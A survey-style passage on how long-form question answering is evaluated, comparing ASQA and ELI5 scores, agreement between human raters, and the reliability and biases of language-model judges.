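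In Huang and colleagues' results, the correlation between length and MAUVE also differs between the two datasets. It is 0.73 on ASQA and −0.45 on ELI5. On ASQA, the models wrote between 26 and 64 words per answer and the human average is 65, so a longer answer was usually closer to the human length. Longer answers tended to be more correct on both datasets (correlations of 0.53 on ASQA and 0.41 on ELI5).

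Peng and colleagues' experiments on transfer between the datasets suggest why MAUVE changes so much on ELI5. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on a few examples from either ELI5 or ASQA, then tested it on ELI5. The table shows the results for their method, FineRef, and two others, including CaLF, an earlier method that trains a model on a filtered selection of its own answers.

| Training method | Claim recall, trained on ELI5 | Claim recall, trained on ASQA | MAUVE, trained on ELI5 | MAUVE, trained on ASQA |
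|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.3 | 19.7 | 60.5 | 41.1 |
| CaLF | 18.4 | 20.4 | 62.7 | 31.3 |
| FineRef | 21.4 | 23.6 | 63.5 | 32.4 |

On ELI5, models trained on ASQA scored 19 to 31 points lower on MAUVE than models trained on ELI5, but about two points higher on claim recall. The gain in claim recall could be chance, since it is about the size of the standard deviation between runs. For CaLF and FineRef, the loss in MAUVE is much too large to be chance. The models trained on ASQA probably wrote ELI5 answers in the style of an ASQA paragraph. Training on ELI5 did not lower FineRef's MAUVE on ASQA, which was 87.2 after training on ELI5 and 84.1 after training on ASQA.

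Gao and colleagues found something similar with a small model they trained on ASQA's paragraphs. On ASQA, it had a higher MAUVE score than ChatGPT (75.8 versus 66.6), although its recall was only 28.4. On ELI5, its MAUVE score was 25.2, compared with 57.2 for ChatGPT.

All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for the strongest models of 2026. Recent papers differ in how many of the scores they report. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) reports correctness, MAUVE and length on both datasets, and treats length as a measure of conciseness because longer outputs may raise recall artificially. *VeriCite* (2025) reports only correctness and citation quality. Without a length score, readers can't tell whether a gain in correctness came with longer answers.

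### Two measurements called correctness

Results on ASQA and ELI5 differ partly because "correctness" means exact-match recall on ASQA and claim recall on ELI5. *VeriCite* lists both under "answer correctness", and *Cite Pretrain* uses the same heading for both scores and for a language model's ratings on two other datasets.

The shared name can lead readers to compare gains that aren't comparable. Peng and colleagues, whose main table labels both scores as exact-match recall, describe their improvement over GPT-4 as "+2.8 EM on ASQA and +7.2 EM on ELI5". The ELI5 gain, from 14.2 to 21.4, is in claim recall. The ASQA scores in their table rise from 41.3 to 43.1, a gain of 1.8 rather than 2.8. The relative gains are 4% on ASQA and 51% on ELI5, but the ASQA score comes from a simple string search and the ELI5 score from an entailment model that misses many implied claims. An average of the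 two gains would therefore have no clear meaning.

ROUGE-L, which Gao and colleagues report in their appendix, is computed the same way on ASQA and ELI5, so it can roughly separate the effect of the measurement from the effect of the dataset. This comparison excludes the ChatGPT version that searches as it writes, because its ROUGE-L score on ASQA looks like a misprint (58.2, when no other system is above 40.1). Across the other 12 systems, the rank correlation between ASQA and ELI5 is 0.75 on ROUGE-L and 0.42 on correctness. This suggests that the systems would rank more similarly on the two datasets if correctness were measured the same way on both.

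The evidence is weak, though, because the two correlations in Huang and colleagues' results are almost the same, at 0.70 for ROUGE-L and 0.66 for correctness. ROUGE-L may also be consistent for the wrong reason, since a model's phrasing habits will raise or lower its word overlap on any dataset.

### When reading documents lowers correctness

The clearest reversal between ASQA and ELI5 in ALCE is whether ChatGPT scores higher with or without retrieved passages. On ELI5, ChatGPT without passages has the highest correctness of all 13 systems, at 18.6, compared with 12.0 when it reads five passages. On ASQA, it scores 38.3 without passages, ranking ninth, and 40.4 with them. The ELI5 results alone might lead a researcher to conclude that retrieval is harmful, while the ASQA results suggest that it helps a little.

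The reversal isn't specific to one version of ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues also tested their 13 models with and without passages, and the table shows the results for three of them.

| Model | ASQA, passages | ASQA, no passages | ELI5, passages | ELI5, no passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (later version) | 40.4 | 37.7 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 41.2 | 29.7 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct 8×7B | 44.1 | 33.9 | 13.9 | 17.4 |

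On ELI5, 12 of the 13 models had higher claim recall without passages, while the smaller Vicuna model scored half a point higher with them. On ASQA, two of the rows without passages repeat figures from elsewhere in the tables and are probably copying errors. The other 11 models scored higher with passages, often by ten points or more.

The passages explain much of this. In ALCE, the top five passages contain 56.8% of the accepted short answers on ASQA but cover only 9.6% of the claims on ELI5. ChatGPT's score of 12.0 on ELI5 is already higher than that coverage. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the search results provided, so a model that follows it on ELI5 has to leave out claims it could otherwise make. The version without passages doesn't get this instruction.

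Gao and colleagues read some of the answers and concluded that irrelevant passages easily distract the models. Length may also contribute, since ChatGPT wrote 108 words per ELI5 answer without passages and 92 with them. Memory is another possible cause, though nobody tested it in ALCE. The passages can't include the original thread, because the researchers removed Reddit pages from the search collection, but ChatGPT may have seen that thread, or similar ones, in training.

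With better passages, ChatGPT does score higher on ELI5 than it does without any, as expected. It scored 21.3 with the five passages that covered the most claims and 18.6 with none, though choosing those passages required knowing the expected answers. The equivalent test on ASQA raised recall from 40.4 to 48.9.

ChatGPT without passages is the best system in the table on some scores and one of the worst on others. It has the lowest MAUVE of the 13 systems on both datasets. On ELI5, its citations fully support only 15.5% of its sentences, compared with 51.1% for the basic version. But it also has the highest ROUGE-L on ELI5, 22.8.

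### Agreement between human answers

It is much clearer what a good answer should contain on ASQA than on ELI5, and human answers to the same question agree far more (an average ROUGE-L of 49.6, compared with 16.9). Stelmakh and colleagues warn that the ASQA figure may be inflated, because both annotators saw the same list of readings and short answers. People who had to find the readings themselves would probably agree less. However, the researchers note that annotators of the earlier AmbigQA dataset agreed fairly well on the readings. Exact-match recall checks for the short answers on the shared list, so the list helps the score even if it exaggerates how much people would agree on their own.

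ASQA and ELI5 also differ in their sources. ASQA's annotators worked from short supporting texts, 225 words on average, and 92% of the words in their answers appear there. The supporting text includes the list of short answers, but even without that list the overlap is 78%. A system that finds the right passages on ASQA therefore has most of the material it needs for an answer.

For ELI5, a program collected supporting web text separately from the human answers. These texts average 858 words, but Fan and colleagues judged them sufficient to answer only 65% of the questions. Reddit users may write from experience, which a system can't retrieve.

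Low agreement makes systems harder to compare on ELI5 because the claims depend on whose answer became the reference. Much of this random variation averages out over 1,000 questions, but any consistent bias toward one kind of answer doesn't. For example, a system that explains things as Reddit users do will keep an advantage over one that gives an equally good textbook explanation.

### Repeated questions and random documents

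ELI5 also has a problem with repeated questions, because people keep asking the same things on Reddit. In a human study, Krishna and colleagues found that at least 81% of the validation questions appear in paraphrased form in the training set, and almost all the rest are on a similar topic to some training question. Fan and colleagues had tried to remove such overlap when they built the dataset, but their method compares words, so it misses questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

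A system trained on ELI5 can therefore score well by remembering the answer to an earlier version of the question. The best answer to a similar training question scored 27.4 on ROUGE-L, three points more than Krishna and colleagues' leading system. The overlap between training and test questions doesn't affect the models in ALCE in the same way, because they had only a few examples in their prompts, though their general training data may have included the forum.

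Krishna and colleagues then tested whether their system used the Wikipedia paragraphs it retrieved. They replaced those paragraphs with random ones and changed nothing else.

| | Retrieved paragraphs | Random paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 24.4 | 24.2 |
| Words shared with the retrieved paragraphs | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Nouns, names and numbers shared with them, beyond those in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% |
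| Readers' preference, main version | 40% | 33% |
| Readers' preference, version with more varied wording | 31% | 37% |

When the system was given random paragraphs instead of retrieved ones, its answers still shared nearly as many words with the retrieved paragraphs. An answer about jellyfish will share words with an article about jellyfish whether or not the writer has read it. Readers slightly preferred the answers from retrieved paragraphs in one version and those from random paragraphs in the other. About 30% of the comparisons were ties. With fewer than 200 judgments per version, neither preference is clear evidence of a difference.

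The human comparison matters because ROUGE-L is too crude to detect when a system uses its sources a little. Both ROUGE-L and the human comparison suggest that this system didn't benefit from retrieval. Other systems on the same leaderboard had the same problem. BART, a language model that reads no documents, scored 20.6 on ROUGE-L, while two systems that combine BART with retrieved passages scored 17.4 and 14.1.

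These 2021 results show that a good ELI5 score is poor evidence that a system uses its sources. Documents can still help on ELI5, where ChatGPT's claim recall rose sharply with well-chosen passages. ASQA is a better test of source use for smaller models such as T5, which can produce few of the short answers from memory, but not for ChatGPT, which does almost as well without passages.

### Why ALCE uses several scores together

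Because the scores depend on different properties of an answer, a shortcut that raises one often lowers another. The table shows this for the two copying shortcuts that Gao and colleagues tried on ASQA, and adds their citation scores.

| Answer | MAUVE | Exact-match recall | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| Top passage, copied | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 |
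| First two sentences, copied | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 |

Both shortcuts get nearly perfect citation scores, because a source always supports a sentence copied from it. Ranked with the 13 systems, the copied passage comes 11th of 14 on recall, but its MAUVE is more than 30 points below that of any system. The two copied sentences come ninth of 14 on MAUVE, just above GPT-4 with five passages, but last on recall by eight points.

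In the same test on ELI5, the copied passage gets a claim recall of 3.0, below all 13 systems, so correctness alone is enough to catch it. The fluency score is needed on ASQA because its questions have short factual answers, and the top passage often contains one of them. On ELI5, one passage rarely covers anything in the Reddit user's answer.

Averaging the scores would lose much of this protection. On ASQA, the 13 systems span 36 points on MAUVE and only 18 on recall, so MAUVE would dominate the average. Vicuna-13B would average 57.3 and GPT-4 with 20 passages 54.7, even though GPT-4's answers contain far more of the expected facts. The two copied sentences would average 43.1, only slightly less than ChatGPT without passages at 45.5. Treating each score as a separate check, as Gao and colleagues do with MAUVE, is safer.

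The researchers tried only these two shortcuts, and the scores might not catch others. For example, a system could copy the first sentence of each of the top five passages. Its answer would end in a complete sentence, which should help its MAUVE, and draw on five sources instead of one, which should help its recall. The shortcut might still be detectable from the answer's length, because five Wikipedia sentences usually run well past the 65 words of a typical ASQA answer.

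## Agreement with human judgement, and language models as judges

Exact-match recall, claim recall, ROUGE-L and MAUVE are cheap substitutes for asking people which answers are good. To test a substitute, researchers collect human judgments of some answers and check how often the score agrees with them. They now often test language models that grade answers in the same way.

### How to test a score against people

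If people rate each answer, for example from 1 to 5, researchers compute the rank correlation between the ratings and the automatic score. If people choose the better of two answers, researchers count the share of pairs in which the chosen answer also has the better score.

Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a score ranks them B, A, C, D. Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.80. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The score picks the answer people prefer in five of the six pairs, or 83%. All three numbers describe the same small disagreement, so a Spearman correlation, a Kendall correlation and a pairwise accuracy aren't comparable with one another.

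Guessing gets half of two-way choices right, and a third if "tie" is also an option. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the first answer gets the higher score in 70% of pairs, and a person also prefers the first answer in 70% of pairs, the two agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. An observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of only 0.52.

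A test of an automatic score also needs the level of agreement between people for comparison, because people don't fully agree with one another either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses an average kappa of 0.801 between people as its baseline and calls a language-model judge human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of that. People often agree much less on long answers.

### What experts prefer

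Xu and colleagues (2023) hired people with a degree and work experience in one of seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare 140 pairs of answers to recent Reddit questions. Of these pairs, 75 contained a highly upvoted Reddit answer and one by GPT-3, and 65 contained a highly upvoted Reddit answer and one with fewer votes. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained each choice in a paragraph. The 260 judgments cost $845.

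The experts chose GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time on average, but the figure ranged from 24.4% in history to 90% in economics and law. The figures for single fields are rough, since some rest on one expert and about ten pairs of answers. The experts chose the answer with more upvotes only 62.4% of the time. Votes therefore seem to be a fairly weak guide to what an expert would choose, which matters for ELI5 because it uses the top-voted answer as the reference.

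Experts in the same field often disagreed. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.40 in economics, about 0.5 in biology and physics, and 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues argue that experts can disagree without any of them being wrong, because an answer has several good qualities and people weigh them differently.

One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. GPT-3 named a hormone and environmental factors, while the Reddit answer gave a single theory about tension in the scalp. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it was more complete, but added that both answers left out genetics. Claim recall would probably have given GPT-3 little credit, since the three claims it checks for would have come from the Reddit answer.

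Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 by crowdworkers from the earlier WebGPT study. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' judgments and six of the crowdworkers'. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The crowdworkers cared more about conciseness and specific details, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. The two groups saw different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

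The researchers then tested 12 automatic scores on 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, taken from the experts' pairs and two earlier studies. The table shows how often five of the scores picked the answer people preferred. BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, and the last two scores come from models trained on human preferences.

| Score | Experts' pairs | WebGPT, against a human answer | WebGPT, two machine answers | Krishna and colleagues, against a human answer | Krishna and colleagues, two machine answers |
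|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 58% | 53% | 53% | 43% | 52% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 57% | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 60% | 48% | 51% | 28% | 52% |
| Longformer, trained | 67% | 62% | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-3, trained | 69% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 51% |
| Agreement between people | 80% | 73% | 73% | – | – |

No score does well in every column. Perplexity gets 28% in one, far below chance, presumably because machine text is more predictable than human text and people in that study mostly preferred the human answer. Even the models trained on WebGPT's comparisons reached at most 62% outside the experts' pairs.

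Scores that measure a single quality did somewhat better. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against evidence documents, picked the answer that people found more factual in 69% of 149 WebGPT pairs, more than any other score. It agreed with people's overall preference 50% to 54% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of using one overall score.

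### Exact match, word overlap and the type of question

Two years later, Xian and Fan compared automatic scores with human ratings of single answers. People rated the correctness and informativeness of 2,079 answers by seven language models to questions from ASQA, ANTIQUE (open questions) and WikiEval (factual questions). The table shows the overall Spearman correlation between each score and the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

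| Score | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 11.4 | −7.9 | 55.8 |
| BERTScore | 16.2 | −24.4 | 55.5 |
| Exact-match recall | 41.4 | – | – |
| Disambig-F1 | 23.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4 judge | 42.0 | 83.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4 judge, detailed criteria | 55.0 | 85.2 | 49.0 |

Exact-match recall does about as well on ASQA as a judge based on GPT-4o, and better than judges based on Claude 3.5 (33.0) and Gemini 2.0 (32.4). It counts only the short answers, which determine whether an ASQA answer is right, while ROUGE-L also counts the wording around them.

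ROUGE-L does well on WikiEval because WikiEval's questions are closed. A correct answer has to contain mostly the same names and terms as the reference, so word overlap is a reasonable sign of quality. ANTIQUE's questions are open, like ELI5's, so a good answer may share few words with the reference.

The row that Xian and Fan label "Average" is not the mean of the seven models' correlations. For ROUGE-L on ANTIQUE, the row gives −7.9, but the mean is about +6. They probably pooled all the answers before computing the correlation, so the figure also reflects differences between models. For example, a model whose answers are long and well liked will tend to lower the ROUGE-L correlation. Both figures are close to zero, so the conclusion about ROUGE-L holds. But the detailed judge's average on ANTIQUE is given as 85.2, which is higher than its correlation for any single model and well above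 the mean of about 71. Some of that correlation probably comes from distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

Disambig-F1's 23.0 is far below the 99.4 that the ASQA paper reported, but that paper compared the averages of six very unequal sources, and averaging mostly cancels out errors on single answers. The ASQA figures here come from only 343 answers to 50 questions, so small gaps between them mean little.

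### Usefulness ratings in ALCE

Gao and colleagues collected usefulness ratings for ChatGPT, ChatGPT with reranking and Vicuna-13B on a random sample of 100 examples. The three systems had similar average ratings on both ELI5 (3.5 to 3.6 out of 5) and ASQA (3.7 to 3.9).

These systems differed much more on the automatic scores. On ASQA, Vicuna's exact-match recall was 31.9, compared with 40.4 for ChatGPT. On ELI5, claim recall was closer, at 10.0 for Vicuna and 12.0 for ChatGPT, but people judged that the cited passages fully supported only 13.4% of Vicuna's sentences, compared with 50.8% of ChatGPT's. The two systems' answers still seemed about equally useful.

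One explanation is that the differences in recall are too small for readers to care about. An 8.5-point gap means Vicuna left out about one more accepted short answer in every 12. The raters also didn't have the list of readings, so they may not have noticed what was missing. Gao and colleagues note that the answers differed in factual correctness, which the ratings hardly reflect. Similarly, the crowdworkers in Xu and colleagues' study paid less attention to facts than the experts did.

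ALCE's abstract reports a strong correlation between its automatic metrics and human judgment, but the evidence for this concerns citations. ALCE's automatic judgments of whether the cited passages support a sentence had a kappa of 0.698 with human judgments. The human ratings of usefulness don't validate exact-match recall or claim recall, because they hardly differ between systems.

### Two larger tests from 2026

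In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) built a harder test of automatic scores. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons according to the abstract, but 1,625 and 7,649 according to the conclusion. The English questions come from recent ELI5 threads and the Chinese ones from exams. The researchers deliberately paired answers that are hard to tell apart, such as two Reddit answers with similar votes or two answers by models of similar strength.

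Each question has an expert-checked reference answer. Annotators listed the reference's key information, looked for it in both answers, and chose the more complete one or declared a tie. Three more people, all with doctorates, later did the same task to set the human level. The table shows how often each method made the same choice as the annotators.

| Method | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
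| People with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ChatEval, a multi-agent judge using GPT-4o | 70.7% | 49.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| FineSurE, a fact-by-fact score | 47.8% | 42.9% | 45.4% |

The best average is 17 points below the human level. Ties account for some of the errors. When the annotators declared a tie, GPT-4o agreed in only 9.2% of the English comparisons and 14.6% of the Chinese ones, and no other judge did better in English. Without the ties, o1-mini's average rises to 65.8% and ROUGE-1's to 55.7%, the latter not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

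*LFQA-E* measures how well a method applies a reference, which its annotators also had to follow. A reader might prefer an answer that makes a good point the reference lacks. Xu and colleagues' experts had no reference and chose freely. On their pairs, Fan, Ling and colleagues report that GPT-5 gets 68.9% right, GPT-4o 70.0% and Qwen2.5-32B 74.2%. These judges are closer to the experts' 80%, but always choosing the longer answer gets 68% of those pairs right.

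Jahan and colleagues aimed for size instead, collecting 1.3 million human choices in their dataset, LFQA-HP-1M. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers assumed people preferred the later of two comments if it had the higher score. On a test sample, GPT-4o picked the human favorite 69.4% of the time, or 69.8% when the prompt included nine detailed criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout reached about 68%.

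Jahan and colleagues' simple statistical model, which uses nine qualities of each answer, scored 68.3%. The test set had only roughly 1,400 pairs, so the gap between this model and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. The model is easier to interpret, but it still relies on language models for several of the nine ratings.

The preferences come from votes and single choices, so no judge could agree with them close to 100% of the time. In the WebGPT study, two people agreed on 73% of comparisons. If human agreement is similar here, GPT-4o's 69% is not far below it.

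### What a language-model judge adds

A language-model judge gets a prompt with the question, one or more answers and usually some criteria, and it writes a rating or picks a winner. Unlike exact match, it can recognize a correct date in a different format. Because it needs no reference answer, the same method works on ASQA, ELI5 and other kinds of questions. In Xian and Fan's results, the GPT-4 judge's correlation with human judgement was at least 0.42 on all three datasets, while ROUGE-L's ranged from about zero to 0.56.

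Judges do best on narrow questions. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) used one to check individual facts in long answers and found it 94% accurate. In *PRBench* (2025), judges and experts decided whether answers to professional tasks met each yes/no criterion on a list. The average kappa with the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the experts themselves.

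On broader comparisons, people may agree with one another so little that a language model judge compares well with them. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare AI-written research reports. Its GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The test had only ten pairs of reports and 50 human judgments, so the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

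### Favoring their own answers

Xian and Fan found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each gave their own ASQA answers higher win rates than the other two judges did. The order of the models stayed the same across judges, so Xian and Fan recommend relying on rankings more than on scores.

A judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because the answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this objection to earlier studies: a strong model compared with a much weaker one could correctly prefer itself every time. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid the problem by comparing different judges' views of the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and then each ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer,

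self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

On average, the eight models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight favored their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Removing the grading criteria did not eliminate the effect, and showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places.

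The problem persists in recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The study compares judges with one another and not with doctors, so we can't tell from it which ranking was right. Still, a researcher who uses one model as both a competitor and the judge risks giving it an advantage.

Splitting the judgment into yes/no criteria doesn't remove self-preference either, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One suggested cause is that a model's own text is predictable to it. But when the paper compared texts that were about equally predictable to the judge, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on coding tasks, where 1 means no bias. On health questions, it was only 1.03. The bias on coding tasks was stronger when the judge correctly identified the text as its own.

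### Sensitivity to the prompt

Small changes in the set-up can change a judge's verdicts. In Xian and Fan's tests on ASQA, a short prompt produced more high ratings than a longer one. They also tried nine arrangements of the prompt's parts, and no single one agreed best with people on all seven models' answers. Agreement dropped sharply for two of the models when the prompt left out the grading criteria.

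*LFQA-E* has similar results. When Fan, Ling and colleagues told the judges to give only a verdict, without reasoning first, Qwen2.5-32B lost 6.2 points on the English questions and GPT-4o lost 0.3. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero helped GPT-4o slightly but cut o1-mini's average from 60.9% to 31.0%. DeepSeek-R1 fell to 2.7% on the English questions, so far below guessing that it probably failed to produce a usable verdict in most cases.

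Jahan and colleagues tested whether the judges' choices were consistent. Sometimes a judge preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its choices fit no ranking. This happened in 4.7% of GPT-4o's cases, 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini's. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two points and hardly affected GPT-4o. But small spelling changes that left the text readable cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about a tenth.

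Giving a judge detailed criteria usually helps, but not always. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with experts on outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens, far longer than an ELI5 answer. Criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 33% to 20% on the content of scientific surveys.

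### Missed factual errors

Xian and Fan found that judges agreed with people slightly better on informativeness than on correctness, and suggested that language models have trouble spotting factual errors. In *LFQA-E*, the two most common kinds of error were failing to penalize irrelevant or incorrect details and failing to pick out an answer's key points.

A reference can make judges much more accurate. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, judges decided whether the final answer of a long analysis was correct. The table shows their accuracy with and without reference information.

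| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 82.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2% | 82.9% |

Without a reference, Qwen3-Max was little better than chance. The main convenience of language-model judges is that they can grade an answer without a reference, but without one they are much less reliable about whether the answer is right.

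When model judges are wrong, they often accept a bad answer. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the errors by its three best small judges were of this kind. Good writing can hide mistakes from human readers too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took a Polish legal exam, and human judges found serious errors in their professional-looking written rulings. One comment was "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model's grades differed substantially from the human ones.

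A reference can also make a judge too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on answers to Korean legal questions and found that it agreed with people 88.3% of the time. The judge sometimes accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the ministry responsible. But when the official answer was short, it tended to penalize correct answers for giving more detail. A judge using ELI5's references could make the same mistake.

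### Panels of judges

Evaluations often use several judges and take a majority vote. This can reduce self-preference, but only if the judges make different mistakes.

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues compared six methods and found no pair with a kappa above 0.43 on the English questions, so the methods often disagreed. ChatEval's multi-agent approach scored nine points higher than a single GPT-4o in English but three points lower in Chinese.

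*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language-model judges 84 cases that a specialized grading model had gotten wrong with high confidence. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. In a second sample, all five judges made the same 12 errors on long-form answers, ten of them about how formal an answer was. A majority vote can't correct an error that every judge makes. On a matter like formality, the human label may also have been the unusual one.
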